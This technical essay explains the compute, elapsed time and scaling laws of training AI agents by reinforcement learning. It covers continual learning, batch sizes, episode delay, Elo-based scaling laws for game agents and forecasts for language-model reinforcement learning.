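An agent that adapts only within its context loses what it has learned when that context ends, and must start again. If it needs 30 attempts to learn a company's booking system and has to use that system in 100 separate conversations, it will spend 3,000 attempts learning it. Continual learning, the ability to keep and build on such experience, would reduce this to about 30. This can be done by having the agent save notes for later conversations or by updating its weights through training.

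Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared both methods on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. A model meets 200 puzzles that use 25 rules, and each rule returns eight times with a new grid. The model pays one point for a wrong answer or an example of the rule, and 16 points if it fails the puzzle. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the system and test it on new puzzles with the same rules and on puzzles with rules it has never met. They measure how many points it saves compared with the same system without any stored experience. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the savings were:

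| What the system keeps | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the model writes for itself | −1% | −1% |
| Every example it has paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Only the changes to the weights clearly helped with new rules. Notes often failed because the model wasn't shown the right one. GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness displayed only six notes, chosen before the next task was known. The right note was among them on 40 of 154 occasions. When instructed to write, test and store a program for each rule, the model saved 74% on familiar rules but still nothing measurable on new ones.

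The weight changes came from imitation rather than rewards. Qwen attempted the puzzles, GLM showed how it would have replied in the same situations, and training adjusted a small LoRA adapter to match GLM's replies. Qwen then solved about 50 of the 100 puzzles with new rules, up from 18. Some of that gain came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 in a simpler setup. Adding experience from a second user with 25 other rules raised the saving on new rules from 29% to 40%, but using four users brought no further gain.

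Lenton and colleagues also tried policy gradients, without success, possibly in part because the rewards contained little information. Each puzzle has nine possible outcomes (success on one of eight tries, or failure), so its rewards carry at most 3.2 bits, or about 630 bits over 200 puzzles. GLM's replies, by contrast, contained whole lines of reasoning.

Training on new tasks can also damage old skills. Lenton and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts caused less forgetting than training on worked examples. However, another 2026 study found severe forgetting over a long sequence of tasks. Lenton and colleagues also cite a study in which a model kept rewriting its memory of notes, which helped at first and then made its performance worse.

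## Converting episodes into computation and days

Training for a million episodes could take a day or several years. The total computation depends on how much each episode requires. The elapsed time also depends on how many episodes have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

### The cost of an episode

The total cost of a training run is

$$C=N\left[L\,(c_{\text{act}}+u\,c_{\text{train}})+c_{\text{env}}+c_{\text{check}}\right]$$

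where N is the number of episodes and L is the number of tokens or frames in each. Generating one token, or choosing the action for one frame, costs c_act. Training on it once costs c_train, and u is the number of times the agent trains on it. The last two terms are the costs per episode of running the environment and checking the result.

For a neural network that uses P parameters per token, generating a token takes about 2P operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training on that token takes about 6P operations, three times as many, because the program must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* uses this factor of three to estimate the computation used to train well-known systems, and its estimates are meant to be accurate only within a factor of two or three.

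Suppose a language model with 8 billion parameters trains once on each of a million episodes of 10,000 tokens. Generating the text takes 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations and training on it takes 4.8 × 10²⁰. If a chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and sustains a third of that, the training takes about 400 chip-hours. Generation would take about 135 chip-hours at the same speed, but in practice it is much slower.

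Other methods divide computation between acting and training differently. Because DQN reuses each interaction about eight times, it spends roughly 24 times as many operations on training as on acting. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, searches through many positions before each move. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate its games and 64 to train its networks.

Running the environment can take more computing time than running the model. According to Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most environments for language models run on ordinary processors in separate servers, and tasks that involve operating a computer often last several hours. If each of the million episodes occupies a virtual machine for three hours, the run needs 3 million machine-hours, compared with about 33,000 if each episode needs only two minutes of unit tests.

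### Why generating text takes longer than training on it

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take about 5 milliseconds to read on a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so when the chip generates a single response, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Generating 300 responses side by side uses the chip much better, because each reading of the parameters serves all 300. In training, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

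*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how collection and training times change with the number of responses per update on fixed hardware. Raising that number from 256 to 1,024 increased collection time only from 39 to 68 seconds, so the hardware produced 2.29 times as many responses per second. In a separate experiment, doubling the number of responses roughly doubled training time, from 101 to 209 seconds.

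Generation takes 65–72% of each training step in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026). In *History Rhymes* (2025), it takes 84–91% when the response limit is 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when the limit is 32,000 or higher. Generation needs a third as many operations as training, so if it takes 70% of the time on the same chips, it performs operations at no more than about a seventh of the rate of training. At that share, generation in the example would take about 940 of roughly 1,350 total chip-hours.

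Real runs can use more computation than this estimate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 68 chip-seconds for each of its 5.3 million episodes. The model uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so the same calculation gives about 22 chip-seconds for a 10,000-token episode. An estimate from operation counts should therefore allow for a total several times higher.

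Speculative decoding reduces the waste in generation. A method that takes little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* reports that this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and the whole training step about 1.4 times as fast in two setups. If the other stages take 30% of a step's time, even instant generation would make the step only about 3.3 times as fast.

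### Throughput and delay

Adding environments increases throughput, the number of episodes completed per hour, but each episode still takes as long as before. In synchronous training, the agent collects a batch of episodes with its present policy, updates the policy, and only then starts the next batch. With U updates, the elapsed time is at least

$$T_{\text{run}}\;\ge\;U\,(t_{\text{episode}}+t_{\text{update}})$$

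Suppose a run needs 1,000 updates, each based on 1,000 eight-hour episodes. If the updates themselves take no time, the results are:

| Environments | Updates in progress at once | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 333 days |
| 10,000 | 1 | 333 days |
| 8,000 | 8 | 42 days |

Running 10,000 environments is no faster than running 1,000, because the other 9,000 would be idle. If each update takes ten minutes, the total rises from 333 days to 340.

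In the last row, a new batch starts every hour without waiting for the previous seven to finish. The total is still 8 million environment-hours. Forty-two days is the best case, because the agent now learns from stale data and may need more updates. Khatri and colleagues use a version of this method in which the chips that generate text receive new parameters as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of a response. The chips that train the model can get at most eight updates ahead.

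In synchronous training, each batch takes as long as its longest episode. If 99% of episodes last one hour and 1% last eight, a batch of 1,000 almost certainly contains an eight-hour episode, so the run still takes 333 days. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a few long responses often determine when a batch finishes and leave much of the hardware underused. Khatri and colleagues limit the delay by stopping the model's reasoning after 12,288 tokens and making it answer, but the model then gets no practice at solutions that need more tokens.

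### The critical batch size

The number of updates also depends on the size of the batch. Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise in an update, so the agent can take a larger step in the right direction. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that many kinds of training roughly follow the formula

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

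where S is the number of updates and E the number of episodes needed to reach a given performance. S_min is the number of updates with an extremely large batch, and E_min is the number of episodes with a very small one. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. At that size, the agent needs twice the minimum of both.

With a minimum of 1,000 updates and a minimum of one million episodes, the critical batch size is 1,000. For eight-hour episodes in synchronous training, the formula gives:

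| Episodes per update | Updates | Total episodes | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 667 days |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million | 367 days |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million | 337 days |

Increasing the episodes per update from 100 to 1,000 saves more than eight years and requires less than twice as many episodes in total. An increase from 10,000 to 100,000 saves a month but requires nine times as many in total.

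McCandlish and colleagues estimate the critical batch size from the noise in the updates. They divide the variance of one episode's contribution by the square of the average contribution. At the maze junction where the right turn always led to the exit and the left turn did so half the time, the estimate is about two episodes. It rises to about 590 if the right turn leads to the exit 2% of the time and the left turn 1%, so large batches are more useful when rewards are rare.

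Across the tasks McCandlish and colleagues tested, the critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a simple image network to more than 10 million steps for the team video game Dota 2. It typically grew at least tenfold during training. The estimate from gradient noise was accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

Li and colleagues tested batch sizes on a language model with 30 billion parameters. They raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in proportion to the square root of the batch size. To reach a target of 77% on two mathematics competitions, the model needed:

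| Responses per update | Updates | Total responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size up to 8,192 responses reduced the number of updates without increasing the total number of responses needed. Beyond that size, the model needed 1.6 times as many responses and the run took longer on fixed hardware, but the number of updates still fell. With enough machines to collect each batch in eight hours, six updates would take two days and 15 would take five. The best batch size therefore depends on whether hardware or the delay in collecting each batch is the main limit.

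The critical size depends on the learning rate as well as the task. In *Two Clocks* (2026), the estimate for one language-model setup falls from about 9,300 responses to 1,900 as the learning rate rises tenfold. The critical size is also a poor guide to the best batch size for agents that learn the values of actions, such as DQN. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the two.

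### Three landmark runs

Three game-playing agents provide reference points for an estimate.

| Agent | Interactions | Operations | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game (2015) | 50 million | about 2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, longest run (2017) | about 4 billion moves | about 3 × 10²³ | 40 days |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | about 10¹³ | 7 × 10²² | 180 days |

OpenAI counts 2.3 × 10¹⁵ training operations for a version of DQN that made 5 million updates. The 2015 DQN agent made 12.5 million updates with a larger network, so it probably used about ten times as many operations.

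Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The four processing units mentioned in the article ran the finished program, and generating the training games took far more hardware. Google DeepMind (2017) reports that the program became even stronger after 40 days. The longer run included about 29 million games, or roughly 4 billion moves at 150 moves per game. Because of its search, AlphaGo Zero used about 10,000 times as many operations per move as OpenAI Five used per step.

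OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it trained on a batch of about 2 million steps every two seconds. At that rate, 180 days of training would give 1.6 × 10¹³ steps, but the batch size varied, so 10¹³ is a safer round figure. At 7.5 steps per second, 10¹³ steps is about 40,000 years of play.

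This run provides a check on the computation formula. The network had 159 million parameters and ran separately for each of the five heroes on a team. At eight operations per parameter, each step took about 6.4 × 10⁹ operations, so 10¹³ steps took about 6.4 × 10²². Berner and colleagues report 6.7 × 10²², though such a close match is partly luck.

The 180 days were spread over ten months, during which the game and the program kept changing. Afterwards, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. Training took two months and about 20% of the computation used for the original, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the original. An estimate based on a finished design can therefore leave out most of the computation and time a project takes.

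### Fast simulators and slow experiments

For simple games and robot tasks, a simulator that runs entirely on one graphics chip can now produce several hundred thousand interactions a second. At 300,000 a second, DQN's 50 million interactions would take less than three minutes, and a billion just under an hour. These times assume that the agent can choose actions that quickly. If the agent is a language model that takes two seconds to choose each action, a faster simulator makes almost no difference.

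Robots have to act in real time. A hundred robots, each acting ten times a second, can gather a billion interactions in 12 days. But if each attempt takes ten minutes, 1,000 synchronous updates take at least seven days, even with a million robots. Resetting and repairing the robots adds to both times.

Laboratory work can be slower still. Patel and AJ note that an agent controlling a furnace's temperature gets fairly quick feedback, whereas biological and manufacturing processes have a limited speed. If growing a cell culture takes three days, 100 successive rounds take 300 days. Growing a thousand cultures per round provides more evidence for each update, but adding cultures beyond the critical batch size hardly reduces the number of rounds needed.

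### Whether longer tasks slow training

Patel and AJ argue that longer tasks slow down training because each round takes longer. For a month-long project with a single reward at the end, the delay could be very long. Its length depends on whether the month is waiting time that nobody can shorten or about 167 hours of a person's work, which an agent may finish faster.

| Month-long project | Length of an episode | 1,000 updates, one at a time | Eight updates overlapped |
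|---|---|---|---|
| A process that takes 30 days | 30 days | 82 years | 10 years |
| 167 hours of work, at human speed | 167 hours | 19 years | 2.4 years |
| The same work, ten times faster | 17 hours | 1.9 years | 87 days |

METR's measurements provide a partial test. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with 50% success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In the January figures, the time horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the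 values for recent models by up to 20%.

If companies had trained each model with 1,000 synchronous updates on tasks as long as its time horizon, and the models had worked at human speed, training would have taken 2.4 days for GPT-4, 149 days for GPT-5 and at least 667 days for Mythos Preview. METR evaluated Mythos Preview seven months after the release of GPT-5, so longer tasks have not slowed progress as this simple calculation predicts. The measurements don't show how much of the delay companies avoided, because they don't show how long the training episodes were or how fast the models worked. The delay may matter more for month-long tasks than it has for tasks of a few hours.

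METR's time-horizon trend doesn't show how fast reinforcement learning works, because METR compares finished models, and companies may also change the pretraining data, network size and tools between models. Time horizons were already growing before companies began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The faster growth since 2024 coincides with that training, but to measure the training's effect, researchers would have to start from one base model, keep the tools the same and vary only the reinforcement learning.

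A model's time horizon can also grow without any training on long tasks. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, a time horizon of 214 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of 0.32% per minute, and a horizon of 16 hours to 0.07%. On half-hour tasks, these failure rates give pass rates of 91% and 98%. Training on half-hour tasks could therefore produce the whole increase, although rewards carry little information at such high pass rates. The calculation assumes that long tasks require no additional skills.

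### Ways round the delay

Dota 2 games can last up to two hours in training. If Berner and colleagues had waited for complete games before each update, they could have made only about 2,200 updates in 180 days. In an early version, games sent their data only when they finished, while the optimiser kept working on older data. New data arrived several hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. In the final version, each game sent data every 256 steps, about once a minute, and the agent made millions of updates.

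The agent could learn from short pieces of a game because it received intermediate rewards, such as rewards for collecting resources, and because a value function estimated the reward that would follow each piece. Berner and colleagues say the intermediate rewards were important for successful training.

At one point, the agent also trained with an effective horizon of about three minutes, so it didn't need to connect every action with the end of a 45-minute game. When Berner and colleagues continued training with longer horizons, up to 6–12 minutes, the agent won more often. An agent can thus learn with a short horizon first and extend it later.

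A month-long software project could similarly have a milestone for each day's work. With one update per day, 1,000 updates would take 2.7 years, compared with 82 years at one update per project. If the agent did a day's work in an hour, the 1,000 updates would take 42 days. However, a milestone can reward the wrong thing, such as code that passes today's tests but makes next week's work harder. The agent learns to avoid this only if later results affect the reward for earlier work.

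Trainers can also save a project at many points and start short episodes from each point in parallel. The agent can then practise the fourth week without first working through the other three. This is easy with software, but nobody can copy a half-finished cell culture exactly. A saved project may also lack the mistakes the agent would have made earlier. Trainers still have to run some complete projects to check whether the short episodes teach the whole task, but they can run them all at once, so the test takes one month instead of a thousand.

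## Predicting progress for agents trained from scratch

To estimate how well an agent will perform after a large training run, researchers train small agents using little computation, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to larger amounts of computation. This works well for pretraining language models because the error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as computation grows. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of that error, and an agent's average return often rises unevenly.

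### Why average return is hard to extrapolate

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use StarPilot, a shooting game from the Procgen collection, to illustrate the problem. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An average return of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent that has this skill needs little more to reach 15 or 20. The learning curve therefore rises slowly at first and then quickly, even if the agent's skill improves steadily.

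Suppose an agent averages 5 points after 10¹⁵ operations, 8 after 10¹⁶ and 18 after 10¹⁷. A straight line fitted to all three results predicts 23 points at 10¹⁸, while a line through the last two predicts 28. Neither prediction is reliable, because the jump from 8 to 18 depends on how the game awards points. With a larger bonus for finishing, the same episodes would produce a differently shaped curve.

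### Measuring performance by the computation it takes

Hilton and colleagues replace the return with a measure they call intrinsic performance. They train a family of networks that differ only in size, and define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least computation any network in the family needs to reach the same average return. Suppose a large network averages 15 points after 10¹⁷ operations, but the most efficient size gets there with 4 × 10¹⁶. Both agents then have an intrinsic performance of 4 × 10¹⁶, and the large network used 2.5 times as much computation as necessary.

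By definition, the best possible intrinsic performance rises in proportion to computation, so that relationship reveals nothing about the task. The useful result is how intrinsic performance I depends on the number of parameters N and the number of interactions E:

$$I=\left[\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{E_0}{E}\right)^{q}\right]^{-1/\beta}$$

The other symbols are constants fitted to the learning curves. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the agent gains experience, and either change raises I. With the constants for StarPilot's hard mode, and with computation measured as parameters times interactions, a network with a million parameters gives:

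| Interactions | Computation used | Intrinsic performance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹³ |
| 200 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2 billion | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The network is the right size for 200 million interactions. It is too large for 20 million and too small for 2 billion, and either mismatch wastes about half the computation. The formula can't convert the last row into a score because no agent in the experiment performed that well. Intrinsic performance therefore helps in choosing a network's size, but it can't predict returns higher than those already observed.

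The formula also implies that a larger network can do little to replace experience. Hilton and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would reach their largest StarPilot network's final performance in about half as many interactions. The infinitely wide network would still need 18 million interactions to average 20 points, about 10,000 times as many as a person needs when playing a slowed-down version of the game.

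For a given amount of computation C, the best network size is proportional to C raised to the power q/(p + q). This exponent is 0.54 for StarPilot's hard mode, so the best use of ten times the computation is a network 3.5 times as large that trains on 2.9 times as many interactions. Hilton and colleagues also measured the exponent on other tasks:

| Task | Exponent | Growth of the best network with 100 times the computation |
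|---|---|---|
| Three Procgen games, easy and hard modes | 0.40–0.65 | 6–20 times |
| Labelling handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.66–0.80 | 21–40 times |
| Dota 2, one player against one | about 0.76 | 33 times |
| Language-model pretraining, for comparison | about 0.50 | 10 times |

These exponents are uncertain. Hilton and colleagues took results from different points in the same training run, but an accurate measurement may need a separate run for each amount of computation, with its own learning-rate schedule. Earlier work on language models used a similar shortcut and found an exponent of 0.73, but a more careful study later found 0.50. The true exponent might be near 0.5 for every task, but Hilton and colleagues' data aren't enough to tell.

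The best size also depends on how much compute the simulator uses. If one simulated step takes as much compute as running a network with 100,000 parameters, replacing a network of that size with one of 1,000 parameters only halves the compute per interaction. The smaller network will usually need far more than twice as many interactions, so a network that uses much less compute than its simulator is rarely a good choice.

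### What a longer horizon costs

The digit-labelling task allowed Hilton and colleagues to change the horizon while keeping everything else the same. At every step, the agent sees a random handwritten digit, names it and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Its answer has no effect on later digits, so only the immediate reward contains information about that answer. The researchers nevertheless made the training program credit each answer with later rewards as well, over a horizon h that ranged from 1 to 256 steps. (This is not the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues, which measures how easily random play reveals good actions.)

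The later rewards add noise to each update. Hilton and colleagues calculated that its variance is approximately

$$\Sigma+\Pi\left(h+\frac{1}{h}-2\right)$$

where Σ is the noise that the task itself produces and Π sets how much noise comes from crediting the wrong rewards. An agent can compensate for twice the variance by averaging over twice as many interactions. The number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be about a + bh, where a and b depend on the network and the target. The measured numbers for 99% accuracy followed this line closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks.

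A longer horizon mainly increased the amount of experience that a network of a given size needed, which changes the coefficient of the scaling law. The exponent also fell from 0.80 to 0.66, but this is probably at least partly measurement error, because the larger networks hadn't trained long enough at long horizons.

This result bears on long-range forecasts of AI. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when transformative AI might arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, thinks the report probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how many parameters such a system would need, and scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to train it. She assumed that the amount of training data grows in proportion to an "effective horizon length", which accounts for sparse and noisy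 rewards as well as delay. Raising this length from one second to one hour therefore multiplies the computation needed for training by 3,600.

In the digit experiment, the number of interactions the agent needs is proportional to the horizon only when the horizon is long. Suppose a is 1 million interactions and b is 20,000. The agent then needs 1.02 million interactions at a horizon of 1 step, 21 million at 1,000 steps and 201 million at 10,000. A forecaster who multiplied the 1-step figure by 1,000 would predict about 1 billion interactions at 1,000 steps, nearly 50 times too many. Multiplying the 1,000-step figure by ten would predict 210 million at 10,000 steps, which is close to the correct number.

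Long tasks can also be harder to learn than this experiment suggests. The digit task needs no exploration and rewards every correct answer, whereas an agent on a long project may go through thousands of episodes before its first reward. Hilton and colleagues measured only the added difficulty of assigning credit over more steps, and they don't know whether *a* is small enough to ignore in realistic tasks.

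In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%, partly because training with short horizons might be enough. The forecast's record so far is weak evidence about the horizon assumption, since other parts of the calculation were also wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an analysis showing that Cotra underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, which comes from higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms.

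### Predicting the experience needed for a fixed score

Another way to avoid extrapolating the return is to choose a target score and predict how much experience the agent needs to reach it. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, do this for agents that learn the values of actions, as DQN does. Their formula for the number of interactions D depends on the replay ratio σ (the number of updates per interaction) and the network size N:

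$$D\approx D_{\min}+\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here D_min is the experience that the agent needs however much computation it uses, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants for the chosen score. Suppose that each of the three terms is 200,000 interactions at first and that both exponents are 1:

| Replay ratio | Relative network size | Interactions | Relative computation |
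|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 600,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 400,000 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 250,000 | 27 |

The first 2.7-fold increase in computation saves 200,000 interactions. A further tenfold increase saves only 150,000, and no amount of computation brings the total below 200,000.

Fu and colleagues tested the formula on four simulated robot tasks. Its average error was 10.0% for the settings used in the fit, 14.9% for settings between them and 18.0% for settings outside their range. With the same computation, raising only the replay ratio required 26% more interactions on average than the best combination of replay ratio and network size, and raising only the network size required 11% more. The researchers recommend starting with a larger network and a slightly higher replay ratio. The batch size should grow with the network, because large batches make small networks fit their own poor value estimates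 too closely.

Each fit applies to a single score. The amount of experience needed for a higher score may not follow any simple curve, so Fu and colleagues extrapolate over the total budget for computation and data instead. The earlier study *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* tested this approach by leaving its two largest budgets out of the fit and predicting the best replay ratio for them. Such a law can help someone decide how to allocate a larger budget, but it doesn't predict the score they will reach.

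### Elo ratings in board games

In two-player games, Elo gives a more predictable measure of progress. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Between random and perfect play, the best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, whatever the size of the board.

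Jones estimates that an agent with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of their games. The win rate is the same in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. A player with ten times as many draws wins ten contests out of eleven, equivalent to a lead of 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this rate, 400 points per tenfold increase in computation, as a reference for judging how efficiently language-model agents use computation.

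Results on small boards also predicted results on large ones. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, so a 9 × 9 board needed about 2,400 times as much as a 5 × 5 board. The prediction error fell exponentially as Jones added more small boards to the fit. When a task's size can be adjusted, researchers can use small versions to estimate how much computation a large one will need.

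Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings are meaningless there. Ratings can also be biased if agents play only against similar agents. Neumann and Gros, who found comparable scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, checked for this bias in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). When they recalculated the ratings using games against agents based on game solvers instead of games between AlphaZero agents, they got almost the same exponent for network size.

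### Elo for agents that play alone

StarPilot is a single-player game, but two agents can compete by playing the same levels separately. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Google DeepMind's Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) reserve 1,024 levels for such contests. The agent with the higher return on a level wins it, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The researchers fit Elo ratings to the win rates between all pairs of agents and set the rating of random play to zero.

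The ratings depend on which agent does better on each level, not by how much. This makes them less sensitive to how a game awards points, but it also means that a predicted gain in Elo can't be converted into a predicted gain in return. For example, an agent that scores 31 on every level always beats one that scores 30 on every level, although its return is only 3% higher.

Zheng and colleagues trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game in which the agent fights enemies and explores a series of underground levels. They used A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned value function. They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size using small amounts of computation. Then they compared networks of different sizes, fitted their laws for size and Elo to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, and tested the predictions at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹.

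| | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10¹⁸ operations | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ operations | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| StarPilot, 10¹⁹ operations | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ operations | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The errors correspond to about 6 percentage points in the win rate between the predicted and the actual agent at 10¹⁸ operations, and about 11 points at 10¹⁹. Both predictions are too high. Average return was much harder to predict. On StarPilot, a similar law for return fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly, and on Craftax it didn't fit even the small runs.

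The small experiments used a lot of compute in total. At 10¹⁷ operations per run, the search covered 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each of four network sizes, with five random seeds for each setting. That is 980 runs and about 10²⁰ operations, ten times as many as a single run at 10¹⁹. A scaling law is therefore most useful when the final run is very large or when several projects can share the fit.

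### Working through the Craftax law

For Craftax, the fitted law is

$$\mathrm{Elo}=223.86\,\log_{10}C-1987$$

where C is the number of training operations. Ten times the computation adds 224 points, and a player with that advantage wins 78% of contests:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-223.86/400}}\approx 0.78$$

Doubling the computation adds 67 points, for a win rate of 60%.

The best network size, measured in operations per frame, grows as the computation C to the power 0.43. With ten times the computation, it is best to use 2.7 times as many operations per frame and train on 3.7 times as many frames. Choosing exactly the right size matters little. On StarPilot, the law overestimated the best size at 10¹⁸ operations by 31%, but this reduced performance by only 8 Elo points.

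The largest Craftax run used 135 billion frames and scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published agent, which used 4 billion. The law predicted the run's Elo but not this score. At 300,000 frames a second, which fast simulators of simple games can reach on one chip, 135 billion frames take more than five days. The 10¹⁹ operations would take about eight hours on a chip that sustains a third of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The law does not account for running the simulator, so if simulation is the bottleneck, a larger network trained on fewer frames may be better.

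Going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations improved the agent less than the law predicts. The agent at 10¹⁹ was rated 98 points above the best agent at 10¹⁸ instead of 224, a win rate of 64% instead of 78%. Its rating was what the law predicts for 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so reaching it took 2.3 times as much computation as predicted. Part of the shortfall may come from the network's size, since Zheng and colleagues tested only one size at 10¹⁹. At 10¹⁸, the size that the law recommended was rated 25 points below the best size.

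Progress may also be slowing down. A straight line can't continue forever in a game with a maximum score, so a sigmoid, which levels off, might fit better. Two environments with one result each at 10¹⁹ are too little evidence to tell. For a budget ten times larger than any in the fit, it would be sensible to plan for at least twice the computation the line predicts.

### When one skill displaces another

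The best network size usually grows with the amount of computation, but Zheng and colleagues found an exception in Craftax. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵.

Their explanation is based on the rules of the game. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level, the door is already open but is surrounded by stone inside a mountain. Fighting is easier than reaching the door, so the agent learns to fight first. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, it learns to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, and stops fighting on the way there.

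An agent that adds a new skill to its old ones benefits from a larger network. Here the agent replaced one skill with another, so it could reuse the same parameters. The smaller network had the advantage because it could process more frames with the same computation.

The success rates for individual achievements support this account, but Zheng and colleagues present it as a conjecture. They connect it to ray interference, a known problem in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Another training method might not have the same problem in Craftax.

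Zheng and colleagues left the results from 10¹⁴ operations out of their Craftax fits, which they could justify only because they also had results from larger runs. Someone with results only from 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁴ operations would have concluded that larger budgets call for smaller networks. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

Plotting the success rate of each skill separately can reveal such a change, even when the average return keeps rising. It also shows which skills are missing from the small runs. In runs of up to 10¹⁴ operations, agents of every size rarely entered the dungeon, so a curve fitted to those runs is based on almost no evidence about how quickly an agent learns to play there.

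## Predicting progress for language models trained by reinforcement

A language model's progress on mathematics or programming is easy to measure as a pass rate on problems held back from training. The pass rate often levels off well below 100%, so a forecast has to estimate where it will level off as well as how fast it will rise.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested such forecasts in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). In most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, the researchers measured its pass rate on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve:

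$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote that the pass rate approaches as C grows. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

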